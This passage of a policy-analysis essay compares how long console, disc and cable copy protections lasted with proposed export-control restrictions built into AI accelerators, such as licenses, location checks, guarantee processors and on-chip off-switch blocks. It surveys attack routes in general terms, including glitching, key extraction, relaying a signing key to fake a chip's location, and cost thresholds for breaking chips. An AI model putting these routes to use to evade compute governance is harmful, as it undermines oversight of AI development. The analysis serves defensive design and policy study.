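| PlayStation 3 | 9 | 4 years, or 12 months after Sony removed Linux |

The Wii had twice as many features as the Xbox and lasted a quarter as long. With the recounted figure for the PlayStation 3, the other three consoles fit Steil's claim perfectly, but three are not much evidence. A count of features is also a poor measure of strength, since attackers need to find only one weakness.

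The disc and cable systems contradict the claim that stronger designs last longer. AACS used far better cryptography than CSS, but owners had a working copying program after ten months, compared with three years for CSS. HDCP had the weakest design on paper, yet its master key did not become public for nine years.

The claim is better supported when the maker and product stay the same. The time to a first break rose from four months on the first Xbox to about a year on the Xbox 360 and more than ten years on the Xbox One, as Microsoft corrected its earlier mistakes. But pirates and hobbyists also had less reason to attack the Xbox One. The Kaplan–Meier method can't separate these two causes because it doesn't adjust for confounding, as D'Arrigo and colleagues point out.

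### Does motive matter more than design?

Steil's table can't be used to measure how motive affects the time protection lasts, because he gives nearly every device the same motive. He says hackers wanted to run Linux or their own programs on all of them except the PlayStation 2 and, in the table's later version, the PlayStation 3. Measuring that effect would require devices that have the same protection but attract hackers for different reasons.

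Many PC game publishers buy the same copy protection, a program called Denuvo, and add it to very different games. William Volckmann studied 86 of these games, released between September 2014 and the end of 2022, according to KitGuru's *Study shows Denuvo is only effective up to 12 weeks after release*. He found that crackers did not break more expensive or better-liked games any faster, according to heise's *Games*.

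This is moderate evidence against the idea that attackers' interest largely determines how long protection lasts. Denuvo is software, and so few people can break it that their personal tastes may matter more than a game's popularity. All 86 games were also worth enough for a publisher to pay for protection, so attackers' motives may differ less among them than between a console that already runs Linux and one that doesn't.

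Volckmann's results also suggest how long protection needs to last. A crack reduced a game's revenue by 15 percent on average during the first twelve weeks, but after that the games earned so little that a crack hardly mattered. A lifetime of 3.5 months, the median in Steil's table, would therefore be enough for a typical PC game but far too short for a console maker that has to earn back its losses over several years.

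The PlayStation 3, the GameCube and HDCP remain the strongest evidence that motive matters, but each has other possible explanations. Motive clearly affects when serious attempts to break a protection begin, but nothing in these records shows that it matters more than design.

### Do newer devices last longer?

Steil took the opposite view, writing that devices were getting hacked more quickly, probably because more people were interested. In his figures, the median lifetime falls from five months for the six devices from 2000 to 2004 to about three weeks for the six from 2005 to 2010. That drop depends on three Apple products in the later group. Among consoles and handhelds alone, the median rises from five months to twelve.

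Consoles launched since 2010 have done better still, mainly at keeping ordinary owners out.

| Consoles | Median time to first break | Median time to usable break |
|---|---|---|
| Xbox, Xbox 360, Wii, PlayStation 3 | 8 months or less | about 1 year |
| Xbox One, PlayStation 4, Switch, PlayStation 5, Switch 2 | 1 year | 4 years 6 months |

Attackers still find a flaw within about a year, but they now need much longer to turn it into a hack that most owners can use. Updates are a likely reason, since they can block most software exploits on consoles whose owners play online.

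The trend may not last. Between March and October 2026, hackers broke the 2013 Xbox One's boot ROM (twelve years after launch), released a PlayStation 5 jailbreak for nearly every firmware version (almost six years after launch) and jailbroke the Switch 2 (sixteen months after launch). PC games show a similar change. Outlook Respawn's *Is Denuvo's anti-piracy era coming to an end* (2026) reports that Denuvo once held off pirates for months, but cracks now appear within weeks. Its protection on *Resident Evil Requiem* lasted just over a month.

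The breaking of three consoles in eight months could be a coincidence. But if better tools were responsible, such as the AI agent that helped with the Switch 2, a device's risk of being broken depends on the calendar date as well as its age. Kaplan–Meier assumes that devices launched early and late have the same chance of surviving to a given age. A sudden improvement in attackers' tools would violate that assumption, and the older lifetimes would then overestimate how long new devices will last.

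### What a sample like this can support

If Steil's twelve devices were a random sample, the 95 percent confidence interval for their median lifetime would run from two weeks to a year. For the nine systems in the second table, the interval for the median time to a usable break would run from thirteen months to nine years. Neither group is a random sample, so the true uncertainty is larger.

Ablon and Bogart studied 207 software exploits and found no statistically significant characteristic that predicted a long or short life, probably because they had too little data, so a dozen devices are too few to reveal one.

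The lifetimes are also not independent of each other. Bushing and segher worked on the Wii, the PlayStation 3 and HDCP, so an illness or a new job for either of them in 2007 could have changed three entries. By Steil's account, the GameCube's lifetime depended partly on how long the Xbox kept hackers busy. Publication dates also depend on rivals, and the Switch's recorded date is partly the result of a race to publish. In *ShofEL2, a Tegra X1 and Nintendo Switch exploit*, fail0verflow explains that several people had found the Switch's boot ROM flaw independently, and that a piracy group might have published first. fail0verflow had hesitated to release its own version for fear of helping pirates. According to Warren, in *Nintendo's Switch can be hacked to run custom apps and games*, two exploits for the flaw came out in the same week.

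Even a small sample can contain a counterexample to a sweeping claim. Twelve years after launch, most Xbox One owners still had no practical way to install Linux, which Steil had called "inevitable" on any popular closed system. TweakTown's *12 years after release, the Xbox One has finally been hacked* (2026) calls the boot ROM attack impractical for widespread use. HDCP is a counterexample to the claim that somebody will quickly exploit any published flaw.

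The records also give a rough idea of how long protection is likely to last. In seven of the nine systems, ordinary owners had a usable break within six years, and in four of those, within about two years. A maker who promises a decade of protection would need to explain why its product would last longer than most of these did.

### Models of time to compromise

Security researchers have also tried to calculate lifetimes from the attacker's work instead of from past devices. McQueen, Boyer and colleagues (2005), in *Time-to-Compromise Model for Cyber Risk Reduction Estimation*, did this for computers in industrial control systems. Their expected time to compromise is

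T = t₁P₁ + t₂(1 − P₁)(1 − u) + t₃u(1 − P₁).

P₁ is the chance that the attacker already has a working exploit, in which case the attack takes t₁, assumed to be one day. Otherwise, the attacker tries to exploit a known flaw, which takes t₂, or about 5.8 days per attempt. If that fails, which has probability u, the attacker has to wait for or discover a new flaw, which takes t₃.

A newly launched device has no publicly known flaws, so P₁ = 0, u = 1 and T is simply t₃:

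t₃ = (1/a − 0.5) × 30.42 + 5.8 days.

Here a is the share of flaws the attacker has the skill to exploit, and 30.42 days is the average time between new flaws in the operating systems that supplied the data. An expert can exploit all of them, so a = 1 and the result is 21 days. A novice can exploit 15 percent, which gives 193 days.

These numbers are useless for predicting how long a console's protection will last. The Xbox One's boot ROM lasted twelve years and four months. To predict that an expert would need that long, one would have to assume that usable flaws turn up about once every 25 years, a figure nobody could have known in 2013.

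The model's structure is more helpful than its output. It separates the attacker's skill from the supply of flaws, and it assumes steady effort, whereas a console's recorded lifetime includes years when perhaps nobody was trying very hard. It also shows why adding protection can achieve so little. In the case study, engineers removed 86 percent of a system's vulnerabilities, but the weakest component still had eleven, so an expert's expected time to compromise the system rose only from 2.9 days to 3.8.

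McQueen and colleagues admit that they had not validated these estimates and that some of their assumptions are wrong, such as that exploits are spread evenly over all flaws. *The β-Time-to-Compromise Metric for Practical Cyber Security Risk Estimation* revises the model to correct mathematical and methodological shortcomings. *Estimating a System's Mean Time-to-Compromise* divides a system into zones and uses a model of predators from biology to represent the attacker's route through them. It is meant for comparing security designs, which is more realistic than predicting the date of a break. Applying any of these models to locked hardware would require records of the attacks on each device, including failed ones, showing how many skilled people took part, for how many hours and with what equipment.

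## Do owners of AI accelerators have more reason and more means to break them?

An owner of restricted AI accelerators would gain more from breaking each device than a console owner does, and could have thousands of devices instead of one. He could pay for an attack himself and use it without ever publishing it. But there are few such owners, and most of their chips sit in large data centers that governments and chip makers can watch. Which of these differences matter most depends largely on the cost of attacking each additional chip.

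### What the restrictions would do

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, but officials have no reliable way of finding out who has a chip after it leaves the country. CNAS's *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), a working paper from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, outlines three restrictions that makers could build into the chips:

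- A license. The chip uses up its license as it calculates, and slows down or stops when the license runs out.
- A limit on connections. The chip can exchange data at high speed with only a certain number of others, so an owner can't join thousands of them to train one large model.
- A location check. Servers in known places send the chip a message and time its reply.

The location check works because no signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometers in a millisecond. If the reply arrives 10 milliseconds after the server's request, the chip is at most 1,500 kilometers away, since the signal has to travel both ways. An owner can make the chip seem farther away by delaying the reply, but he can't make it seem nearer unless he extracts its signing key. He can then put the key in another machine close to the server to answer instead.

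IFP's *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification* proposes adding a limit on the computation used to train a single model, which an owner could exceed only with a valid license.

The stricter proposals are also the least developed. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rates software location checks as achievable soon and cites an estimate that they would cost less than $1 million over several years. Metering a chip's computation and switching it off remotely still need research. In a licensing scheme from the research organization RAND, a GPU without a license would fall to 1 percent of its normal performance, so its owner would gain nearly the whole value of the chip by breaking the restriction.

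### The comparison with DRM

The security researcher Chris Rohlf (2024) argued that such schemes are very similar to DRM (digital rights management, the usual name for content protection). In both, a device in its owner's possession checks a signed license before doing what the owner wants. Rohlf expected a much more determined attack than any DRM system has faced, because these schemes are meant to enforce export controls against a rival state. An adversary, he wrote, "will invest significantly more resources into it than any iPhone jailbreak attempt." He concluded that makers should assume somebody will find and exploit any flaw, and that only a near-perfect implementation would have lasting value.

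Rohlf was responding partly to CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), which cites the iPhone as evidence that such restrictions can work. Apple's chips prevent owners from installing unauthorized apps, and the later CNAS paper calls the iPhone's Secure Enclave, a separate security processor, "highly reliable." Rohlf agreed that the Secure Enclave had largely held up in recent years, but he didn't think its record would carry over to accelerators.

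The first iPhone lasted eleven days in Steil's table, and a permanent boot ROM flaw called checkm8 still lets owners jailbreak many older models. Newer models are much harder to attack. *WEN ETA JB* (Benoist-Vanderbeken and Perigaud, 2019) reported that a broker was offering $2 million for a complete set of exploits that could take over an iPhone remotely. An owner attacking his own phone has an easier task, so $2 million probably overstates what he would have to spend.

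Even so, that sum is small compared with the value of a large batch of accelerators. The later CNAS paper mentions a smuggling case involving 2,400 AI chips. At an assumed price of $30,000 each, those chips would be worth $72 million, or 36 times what the broker was offering. Many iPhone owners also benefit from Apple's restrictions, which deter theft and protect their data. The owner of an accelerator that stops working when its license expires gets no comparable benefit.

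CNAS and Rohlf disagree less than they seem to in this exchange. CNAS acknowledges that makers don't normally design commercial security features to withstand a well-resourced attacker with physical access, and estimates that leading firms would need 18 months to four years to harden them. It uses the iPhone to show that the basic mechanism works, and leaves open whether today's version is strong enough. They disagree mainly about how much a few years of engineering can achieve. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) still lists robust protection against tampering, possibly by states, as an open problem.

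Lennart Heim, who studies the governance of computing power, has been more guarded than CNAS. Heim and colleagues considered it "highly feasible" for cloud companies to monitor and restrict their customers, according to Ansari, but judged detailed checks of a workload inside an enclave "currently not possible without directly observing customer code or data." Another paper Heim co-wrote called remote enforcement through hardware "highly speculative" and "unproven." This suggests relying on the cloud company when it can be trusted, but that approach doesn't cover an owner who is himself the adversary.

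### When an attack pays

An attacker first spends a fixed amount F on finding a break. He then spends m on applying it to each device and gains v from each device he frees. With N devices, the attack pays if

N(v − m) > F, or N > F/(v − m),

as long as v is greater than m. If it isn't, the attack loses money however many devices he has. These invented figures show how consoles and accelerators might compare:

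| | Console | Accelerator |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of finding the break (F) | $300,000 | $30 million |
| Cost per device (m) | $100 | $5,000 |
| Gain per device (v) | $600 | $20,000 |
| Devices needed to break even | 600 | 2,000 |

In this example, breaking the accelerator costs a hundred times as much as breaking the console, but the attacker needs only about three times as many devices to break even. The 600 consoles probably belong to 600 people, none of whom would spend $300,000, so somebody has to find the break and sell it to the others, at the risk that a free version appears first. The 2,000 accelerators could all belong to one company, which can compare the cost with its own savings and doesn't need to advertise the break. The smuggler with 2,400 chips would gain $6 million after paying for the break.

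The example assumes the attack is certain to succeed. If the owner thinks it has only a one-in-four chance, and he pays the cost per device only if it works, he needs four times as many accelerators, or 8,000. Felix Domke thought this uncertainty deterred companies from trying to be the first to break a console. A state or a very large company can bear the risk more easily than a modchip seller.

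For a very large owner, F hardly matters. With 100,000 accelerators, the attack in the table brings a profit of $1.47 billion. Better security that doubled F to $60 million would cut that profit by only 2 percent, while doubling m to $10,000 would cut it by about a third. If m reached $20,000, nobody would have a financial reason to attack.

This supports Rohlf's demand that the cost of an attack should grow at least in proportion to the number of chips. His example of a bad design has the same memory bug in every chip, so an attacker could use one exploit on all of them. In his better design, each chip derives its own secret from tiny manufacturing variations, and the attacker needs special hardware to extract each secret. A maker who wants to deter large owners should therefore care more about making the thousandth chip expensive to attack than the first.

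### Nvidia's limit on cryptocurrency mining

Nvidia has already restricted what its customers could calculate on chips they owned. In early 2021 gamers were struggling to buy graphics cards because people were using them to mine Ethereum, a cryptocurrency that then paid people for repeating a particular calculation. On 18 February Nvidia announced that its next gaming card, the RTX 3060, would mine Ethereum at about half speed, and that it would sell miners a separate line of cards. Wuebbling (2021) explained in *GeForce Is Made for Gaming, CMP Is Made to Mine* that the RTX 3060's driver, the software that controls the card, would detect features of the Ethereum calculation and slow the card down. The RTX 3060 went on sale on 25 February.

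Nvidia caused the first failure by releasing a driver for developers that lacked part of the limiter. Smith (2021) reported this in *NVIDIA Fumbles, Releases GeForce RTX 3060 Driver Without Anti-Mining Throttle* on 16 March, 19 days after the launch. The card ran only drivers that Nvidia had signed, which included this one. Withdrawing the driver achieved nothing, because many people had copies and it had no expiry date. Every earlier driver for the card had included the full limiter, so miners could not have got around it by installing an older version. The mistake did less damage than it might have, because the driver ran on Windows, while large mining companies preferred Linux, and because some of the driver's other checks still worked.

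Nvidia then extended the limiter to newly made RTX 3080, 3070 and 3060 Ti cards, as Slashdot's *Nvidia is Nerfing New RTX 3080 and 3070 Cards for Ethereum Cryptocurrency* reported on 18 May 2021. By August the mining company NiceHash had software that reached 70 percent of full mining speed, according to TechPowerUp's *NiceHash Announces That They Have Fully Unlocked NVIDIA Lite Hash Rate Cards*. The software recovered two-fifths of the speed the limiter had removed.

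On 7 May 2022 NiceHash announced a version of its mining software that restored full speed on some Nvidia cards (The Block's *Crypto mining platform NiceHash says it developed workaround to Nvidia hash rate* (2022)). It covered every limited model except two, and a Polish testing team confirmed that it worked. The two exceptions, both released that year, had a third version of the limiter. Later in May, NiceHash got them to 90 percent of full speed, according to Tom's Hardware's *NiceHash Announces 90% LHRv3 Unlock for RTX 3050 and 3080 12GB*.

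The full defeat came a little over 14 months after the first card went on sale, and just under a year after Nvidia extended the limiter. Miners had little time to benefit, because Ethereum stopped using mining in September 2022. Nvidia removed the limiter the next month, in a driver whose release notes didn't mention the change (TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Removes Hashrate Limiter for RTX 30-series LHR GPUs in the Latest* (2022)). PC Gamer's *Nvidia kills mostly meaningless crypto-mining limiter on RTX 30-series GPUs* reports that one card sped up from 75 to 103 million calculations a second in a test, but that mining was still far from profitable at the higher speed.

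In March 2021 an unrestricted RTX 3060 earned about $5 a day, so the limiter cost its owner at least $2.50 a day, or roughly $900 over a year at those prices. Owners could download NiceHash's attack, so m was close to zero. Even if the attack had cost $900,000 to develop, a year of the extra earnings from 1,000 cards would have covered it.

Nvidia's mining limiter is the closest precedent for a restriction on AI chips, but an imperfect one. Nvidia had less reason than a government would to make it strong, because it lost no sales when miners bought gaming cards. One of Smith's readers doubted that the effort had ever been serious. The attackers, however, were software companies without a state's resources. The funding call *New funding round on hardware-enabled mechanisms (HEMs)* lists the limiter and the iPhone as examples of ordinary hardware security enforcing rules. Nvidia did use signature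 checks, but they didn't stop the miners.

To limit AI training, a chip would have to recognize the forbidden work, a difficulty the mining limiter also faced. Ansari reports that classifiers have identified AI training with 95 percent accuracy from signs such as power use and network traffic. Nobody has systematically tested them against owners who disguise their work. A license that covers all computation avoids this problem but inconveniences every honest customer.

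### Companies, private groups and states

Ansari divides the likely attackers on a restricted chip into three tiers.

| Attacker | Likely methods | What the protection has to achieve |
|---|---|---|
| Companies avoiding license fees or reporting rules | Altered firmware, disguised workloads, flaws in the license check | Make cheating cost more than complying |
| Well-funded private groups in permissive countries | Side-channel attacks and glitching on selected chips | Make cheating cost more than complying |
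| States with semiconductor laboratories | Rewiring circuits inside a chip, probing it for secrets, hiding a backdoor during manufacture | Leave evidence that inspectors can find |

Ansari thinks existing techniques can in principle stop most of what companies would try. States can defeat much stronger protection, but opening and rewiring thousands of chips one at a time would be too expensive even for them. Ansari therefore worries more about a state corrupting the design or the factory, which would put a backdoor in every chip of a production run. *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers and colleagues, 2026) reviews the defenses against such tampering and finds that no single technique is sufficient.

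The tiers probably underestimate what a company can do. Ansari expects companies to attack mostly through software, but in 2025 researchers extracted attestation keys from server processors with less than $1,000 of equipment, and one expert glitched the Xbox One's boot ROM in about two years. A company with a thousand restricted chips could hire people with those skills. Legal and reputational risks may deter it more than technical difficulty, but how much those risks matter depends on the country it operates in.

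A slow physical attack can still scale if the attacker doesn't have to repeat it on every chip. Andrew Huang needed only one Xbox to get a key that all of them shared.

Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, also distinguish between covert and overt adversaries. A covert adversary wants to appear to comply, so chips that show signs of tampering may be enough to deter him. An overt adversary doesn't care who finds out, so the chip would have to disable itself before he got past the restriction. A state could be a covert adversary while it is party to a treaty and an overt one after leaving it. A smuggler's chips are already illegal, so evidence of tampering adds little to his legal risk.

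### How long the protection has to last

A restriction on a chip only needs to last until the chip is obsolete. Petrie and Aarne cite an estimate, based on work by the research institute Epoch AI, that an accelerator generation stops being useful for frontier AI development 2.7 to 3.9 years after its successor launches. If new generations come out one to two years apart, a chip stays useful for frontier development for about 3.7 to 5.9 years after its own first sale.

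Seven of the nine disc, cable and console systems in the earlier comparison had a first break within 3.7 years. Five had a usable break by then, and seven did within 5.9 years. For accelerators, the date of the first break is often more relevant, because a company with 10,000 chips can employ engineers to turn an awkward demonstration into something that works in its own data center. But some first breaks would not help such a company, just as early exploits on the PlayStation 5 and Switch 2 gave console owners very little.

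A late break is still worth less than an early one. Suppose the $20,000 gain from freeing an accelerator falls steadily to zero over four years, while the other costs stay the same.

| Time until the break | Gain left per chip | Gain after the $5,000 cost | Chips needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| At launch | $20,000 | $15,000 | 2,000 |
| 1 year | $15,000 | $10,000 | 3,000 |
| 2 years | $10,000 | $5,000 | 6,000 |
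| 3 years | $5,000 | $0 | Never pays |

In this example, a design that resists attack for three years lasts long enough, though a console maker might consider that a failure. But the calculation treats each generation separately. If the maker reuses its security design, attackers start on the next generation with most of the work done, as happened with AACS players, and they may break it much sooner than they broke the first.

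Obsolescence also helps only with restrictions on frontier AI. CNAS points out that better chips and algorithms steadily reduce the hardware needed to reach any particular capability. If the aim is to keep someone from building a model with a particular dangerous capability, a five-year-old chip may become more of a concern as it ages, because newer software lets it do more. That restriction would have to keep working after the chip is no longer at the frontier.

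Any restriction would also take years to matter. Petrie and Aarne allow one to four years for makers to add new security hardware to all leading designs. Adding the time older chips take to become obsolete gives 3.7 to 7.9 years before protected chips fully replace unprotected ones in frontier work. Until then, somebody who wants unrestricted computing power may find it easier to buy older chips than to break new ones. Rohlf similarly argues that a restriction gives no protection if an adversary can get equally capable chips without it from another country, and he noted that China had signaled plans to start 18 or more semiconductor projects in 2024.

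### What favors the makers

Console makers had to deal with millions of customers in private homes, whereas large accelerator owners need buildings, cooling and a lot of electricity. If each accelerator draws 1.5 kilowatts, including its share of cooling and networking, a cluster of 100,000 needs 150 megawatts, which is hard to hide from an electricity company or a satellite with a thermal camera. The 2,000 accelerators at the break-even point need only 3 megawatts, which an ordinary factory might use.

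Monitoring electricity use also can't distinguish training an AI model from simulating the climate, and Ansari found no published figures on how often it raises false alarms. Training is also becoming easier to spread across distant sites. Startups have already trained models with up to 10 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model) on machines on different continents, over ordinary internet connections. One project exchanged data only once every 38 minutes. Frontier developers still depend on large clusters, but an owner who wants to avoid attention would have reason to accept some loss of efficiency.

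Visibility matters because discovery can cost an owner far more than the attack does. In the example with 100,000 accelerators, each chip brought a net gain of $15,000. If inspectors would confiscate every altered chip, each worth $30,000, a 50 percent chance of discovery would cost the owner an average of $15,000 per chip and cancel the gain. Unlike F, this cost grows with the number of chips, so it deters large owners even when better security alone might not. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* applies a similar standard even to hostile states, requiring only that any evasion be very likely to be caught or too small to matter.

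Inspections can fail. The smuggler with 2,400 chips set up a company in Malaysia, installed the chips in a local data center to fool inspectors, and then shipped them to China.

Makers can also use an owner's dependence on them. An accelerator license that has to be renewed can require the latest firmware, and CNAS sees this as a way to force owners to install security fixes. Sony has a similar hold over PlayStation 5 owners who want to play online. But an owner who has disabled the license check doesn't need to renew the license. One of Smith's readers noted that people who bought mining cards had no use for new features and so no reason to update their drivers. AI developers do want new software and replacement parts, so withholding these would hurt them more than miners, at least if they bought the chips legally.

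Fewer owners also means fewer outsiders looking for flaws. Hobbyists and pirates found most of the console breaks, and few of them can afford an accelerator. But hobbyists also published what they found, so the makers learned what to fix. Large owners and states have good reason to keep their discoveries secret. CNAS recommends bug bounties and a public prize for finding security flaws in today's AI chips, which could bring some of those discoveries into the open.

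### AI as attacker and defender

AI tools have begun to reduce the skilled labor needed to find a flaw, as with the Switch 2 jailbreak and the PlayStation 5 hypervisor flaw of October 2026. Two cases are too few to show how much faster attacks have become, but there was already evidence that automation could replace some of this labor. Ansari cites research in which older automated tools rediscovered flaws in small embedded enclaves that people had previously found only by hand.

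In the incentive model, AI mainly reduces F, the cost of finding a break. If it cut F from $30 million to $3 million, the break-even point would fall from 2,000 accelerators to 200. Far more owners have 200 accelerators than have 2,000, and these smaller owners are much harder to monitor. Unlike console owners, the owner of a large cluster can also use the protected hardware to search for a break, by running thousands of copies of a bug-finding model on it.

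Makers can use the same AI tools earlier and with better information. Nvidia has its own source code and chip designs, while an outsider may first have to extract the firmware and work out what it does. This advantage is greatest while a chip is still in development, because the maker can fix even the boot ROM. Once the chip is on sale, the maker can fix only the firmware that it can update. AI is therefore most dangerous to existing hardware, whose designers had weaker tools for finding mistakes than attackers have now. Restrictions that governments add to today's accelerators by firmware update would depend on such hardware.

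AI models can also write mathematical proofs that a program lacks certain kinds of mistakes, and a simple program can check those proofs. A proof that the code never writes outside its assigned memory would have ruled out the Switch's boot ROM flaw and the bug that opened the PlayStation 3's isolated core. Both were among the most damaging software bugs in the console records. A boot ROM is also small enough to be a good candidate for a proof.

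A proof about a program assumes that the processor carries out each instruction correctly. Markus Gaasedelen's glitches made the Xbox One's processor carry out instructions incorrectly, even though its boot ROM reportedly had no bugs. Proofs about the code on a device also would not have stopped Nvidia from releasing a driver by mistake or Sony from repeating a random number, because they made those mistakes before anything reached the device.

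Proofs could still make a large difference to the economics, because software bugs give attackers a cheap class break. Without those bugs, an owner may have to open each server, attach equipment and perhaps damage some of the chips. That work raises m, and an inspector might notice it. This benefit disappears if one physical attack reveals a secret that many chips share, or if a single faulty check unlocks the whole chip. To avoid the second problem, *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) proposes putting thousands of separate security blocks on each chip.

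## Can AI accelerators be built to resist their owners, or to show that they were opened?

Makers could probably use existing methods to build an accelerator that is hard to open without leaving traces. It is much harder to build one that a hostile state cannot break into in its own laboratory. Petrie and Aarne think such a state could probably defeat even the best enclosures now available. How much that matters depends on what the protection is for.

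### Evidence about the past, promises about the future

A maker can design a chip to prevent tampering, to disable itself when somebody tampers with it, or to keep evidence of tampering that an inspector can find later. People often call all three "tamper-proofing", but each needs different hardware.

Petrie and Aarne argue that evidence of tampering is enough for checking how someone has already used the chips. Suppose an AI developer agrees not to train models above a certain size, and its accelerators keep signed records of their work. An inspector who visits after a year can rely on the records if the enclosures are intact. If some have been opened, she can't, but the developer will have to explain why they were opened.

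A promise about next year's use also has to bind a government that may openly break a treaty. A broken seal won't stop that government from training anything it likes, so its promise is credible only if the chip has a tamper response.

Tamper evidence is meant for use against covert adversaries, who want to appear to comply. Petrie and Aarne mention Volkswagen, where dozens of employees worked on changes that let cars wrongly pass emissions tests.

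### A guarantee processor in a sealed enclosure

In Petrie and Aarne's own design, a small "guarantee processor" monitors the accelerator and checks its work against agreed rules, and a secure enclosure keeps the owner away from both the processor and the accelerator.

They think the network card is the most promising place for outside engineers to add the guarantee processor. Training a large model requires many accelerators to exchange data constantly, so a processor in the network card could record which chips are working together and block connections that the rules forbid. It could also read the accelerator's memory. When a job finishes, the processor would sign a certificate stating, for example, that the job stayed below a limit on computation. The developer could show the certificate to a regulator without revealing the model.

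To check that the accelerator is doing what its owner declares, the guarantee processor would recalculate a random sample of the work. Petrie and Aarne would like it to be as powerful as one of the 192 processing units on Nvidia's Blackwell chip, so it could recheck about half a percent of all operations. This is enough to catch cheating on any large scale. If the owner falsely declares 1,000 operations of equal size, the chance that none of them is in the sample is

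(1 − 1/192)^1000 ≈ 0.005,

or about half a percent.

The owner also has to trust the guarantee processor, which could contain a hidden means of spying or sabotage. Petrie and Aarne suggest publishing its design and comparing it with scans of randomly chosen chips. Another option is to install three processors from different manufacturers and let the majority decide when they disagree. Changing the rules would require signatures from several parties, so no single government could impose a change.

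To stop owners from ignoring updates, each license would specify the oldest permitted version of the rules. With three-month licenses, an owner could delay an update by three months at most. Film studios could not force owners of disc players to update in this way, because revoked players kept playing old discs.

The enclosure can surround the hardware with a fine mesh of conductors. Cutting or moving the mesh changes its electrical properties, which sensors detect. Other sensors can detect lasers, radiation, voltage glitches and sudden changes in temperature, and a battery keeps them running when somebody unplugs the machine. The enclosure could disable the accelerator by discharging a large capacitor into the chip. Alternatively, the maker could build in thousands of one-time switches that permanently change the chip's circuits, or coat the chip with a material that burns intensely when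 triggered.

A simpler enclosure needs no battery and derives a secret key from small electrical irregularities in its own walls. Opening it destroys the key, so the chip can't decrypt something it needs to run, such as its firmware. But if all the chips use the same firmware, one dishonest employee of the manufacturer could cause a class break by leaking it. Every chip could then be unlocked, even though opening an enclosure would still destroy its key.

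Makers of cryptographic hardware have used enclosures like these for decades. In April 2025, only four devices held the highest rating under the US government's certification scheme. Petrie and Aarne knew of no public break of any of them, though researchers had broken an older IBM device. As with the later Xbox One models, a shortage of determined attackers may explain part of this record. Petrie and Aarne also say it is hard to estimate how much a state would have to spend to break each additional unit, which is the figure a large owner would care about most.

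### Thousands of small locks on one chip

James Petrie has also proposed a design that doesn't depend on an enclosure. In *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, he spreads thousands of independent security blocks across the accelerator chip. Each block controls a small but essential function, such as a switch that sends data left or right. It works like this:

1. When the chip powers on, the block has a usage allowance of zero.
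2. The block generates a random 128-bit number, which the owner passes to a licensing authority.
3. The authority signs the number with its private key and returns the signature as a license.
4. The block checks the signature with a public key built into its circuits, then increases its allowance.
5. Every operation uses up some of the allowance, and at zero the block stops working.

A license is valid only for the random number it was issued for, so the owner can't use it again. Even if a million chips had 10,000 blocks each, and every block received two licenses a day for five years, the authority would issue about 3.7 × 10^13 licenses. There are 3.4 × 10^38 possible numbers, so a repeat that helps the owner is extremely unlikely.

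The blocks would take up little space. A compact circuit for checking signatures needs about 9,000 logic gates with roughly four transistors each, or 36,000 transistors, which Petrie rounds up to 40,000. For 10,000 blocks, that makes

10,000 × 40,000 = 400 million transistors,

or 0.5 percent of the 80 billion on Nvidia's H100.

Ansari thinks 40,000 transistors per block is too few, because experience with smart cards shows that protection against side channels and glitching takes up space. But blocks five times as large would still use only 2.5 percent of the chip. The main design also has little need for side-channel protection, because its blocks only check signatures and contain no secret to leak. Some of Petrie's alternative blocks store secret keys and would need that protection, and all the blocks would need protection against glitching.

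The large number of blocks in Petrie's design is meant to defeat physical attacks. Markus Gaasedelen needed two successful glitches to get past the Xbox One's boot ROM. An attacker facing Petrie's design would need to glitch thousands of separate circuits that run checks at random times. Rewiring the blocks with an ion beam would take thousands of precise edits per chip, and each edit could damage the essential circuit beside it.

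But extra copies don't protect against failures that affect all the blocks at once. A mistake in the block's logic, for example, would be in all 10,000 copies. Petrie therefore recommends putting several different designs on each chip, including some that use other kinds of cryptography or none. The maker would also have to confirm that owners can't route their calculations around the blocks.

The authority's private key is the most dangerous secret in the scheme. Nobody can replace the matching public key after the chip is made, so an owner who obtained the private key could license his own chips for as long as they lasted. Petrie suggests requiring several parties to cooperate to use the key, and giving different batches of chips different keys. The main design also uses ECDSA, the signature scheme that Sony used for the PlayStation 3. Each ECDSA signature needs a new random number, and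 Sony reused the same one. The authority would have to avoid that mistake while signing trillions of licenses.

### How the designs would have fared in earlier attacks

The records of consoles, processors and graphics cards give a rough way to compare the designs.

| Past failure | Guarantee processor in an enclosure | Thousands of security blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Xbox key read from the circuit board | Stopped, unless the owner could get through the enclosure | Stopped, since the main block design stores no secret key |
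| Glitching of the Xbox 360 and Xbox One | Probably stopped, since attackers had to attach wires to the board | Much harder, since thousands of checks must fail |
| TEE.fail, which tapped server memory | Stopped if the memory is inside the enclosure | Not stopped, since the blocks don't protect memory |
| Switch boot ROM bug, exploited over USB | Not stopped, since the attack used an ordinary port | Less likely in a fixed circuit, but a mistake would affect every copy |
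| PlayStation 3 signing key | Not stopped | Not stopped, and the public key can't be replaced |
| Nvidia's accidental release of an unrestricted driver | Probably stopped, if several parties must sign each update | Less damaging, since a mistaken license soon runs out |

TEE.fail also shows why it matters where the enclosure's wall sits, since anything that crosses the wall needs encryption. Petrie and Aarne estimate that encrypting the H100's fast links to other accelerators would take about 3 percent of its computing power, and encrypting all its memory traffic about 11 percent. Putting the memory inside the enclosure would use less computing power than encrypting that traffic.

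Ansari compares the designs similarly. The security blocks have no single boundary for an attacker to break through, but they are exposed all over the chip. An enclosure is easier to harden, but all the security depends on it, and nobody has published how much the accelerator would slow down if all its data passed through the guarantee processor. A third option, adapting the performance counters already on Nvidia's chips, is the cheapest, but Ansari considers it the weakest because the counters are meant for finding faults and firmware can access them. He would use the counters for domestic regulation, where cloud companies cooperate, and enclosed processors for international agreements.

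### The case for inspection

Ansari thinks the hardware doesn't have to be tamper-proof, as long as a state that attacks its own chips leaves evidence. His model is the International Atomic Energy Agency, which can't physically prevent a country from diverting nuclear material but makes diversion hard to hide by combining accounts of the material, inspections, cameras and satellite images. Inspecting data centers also doesn't require a new chip.

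An inspector doesn't have to examine every accelerator. If the owner has altered a share f of them, and she recognizes an altered one with probability d, then checking n randomly chosen chips gives her a chance of about

1 − (1 − fd)^n
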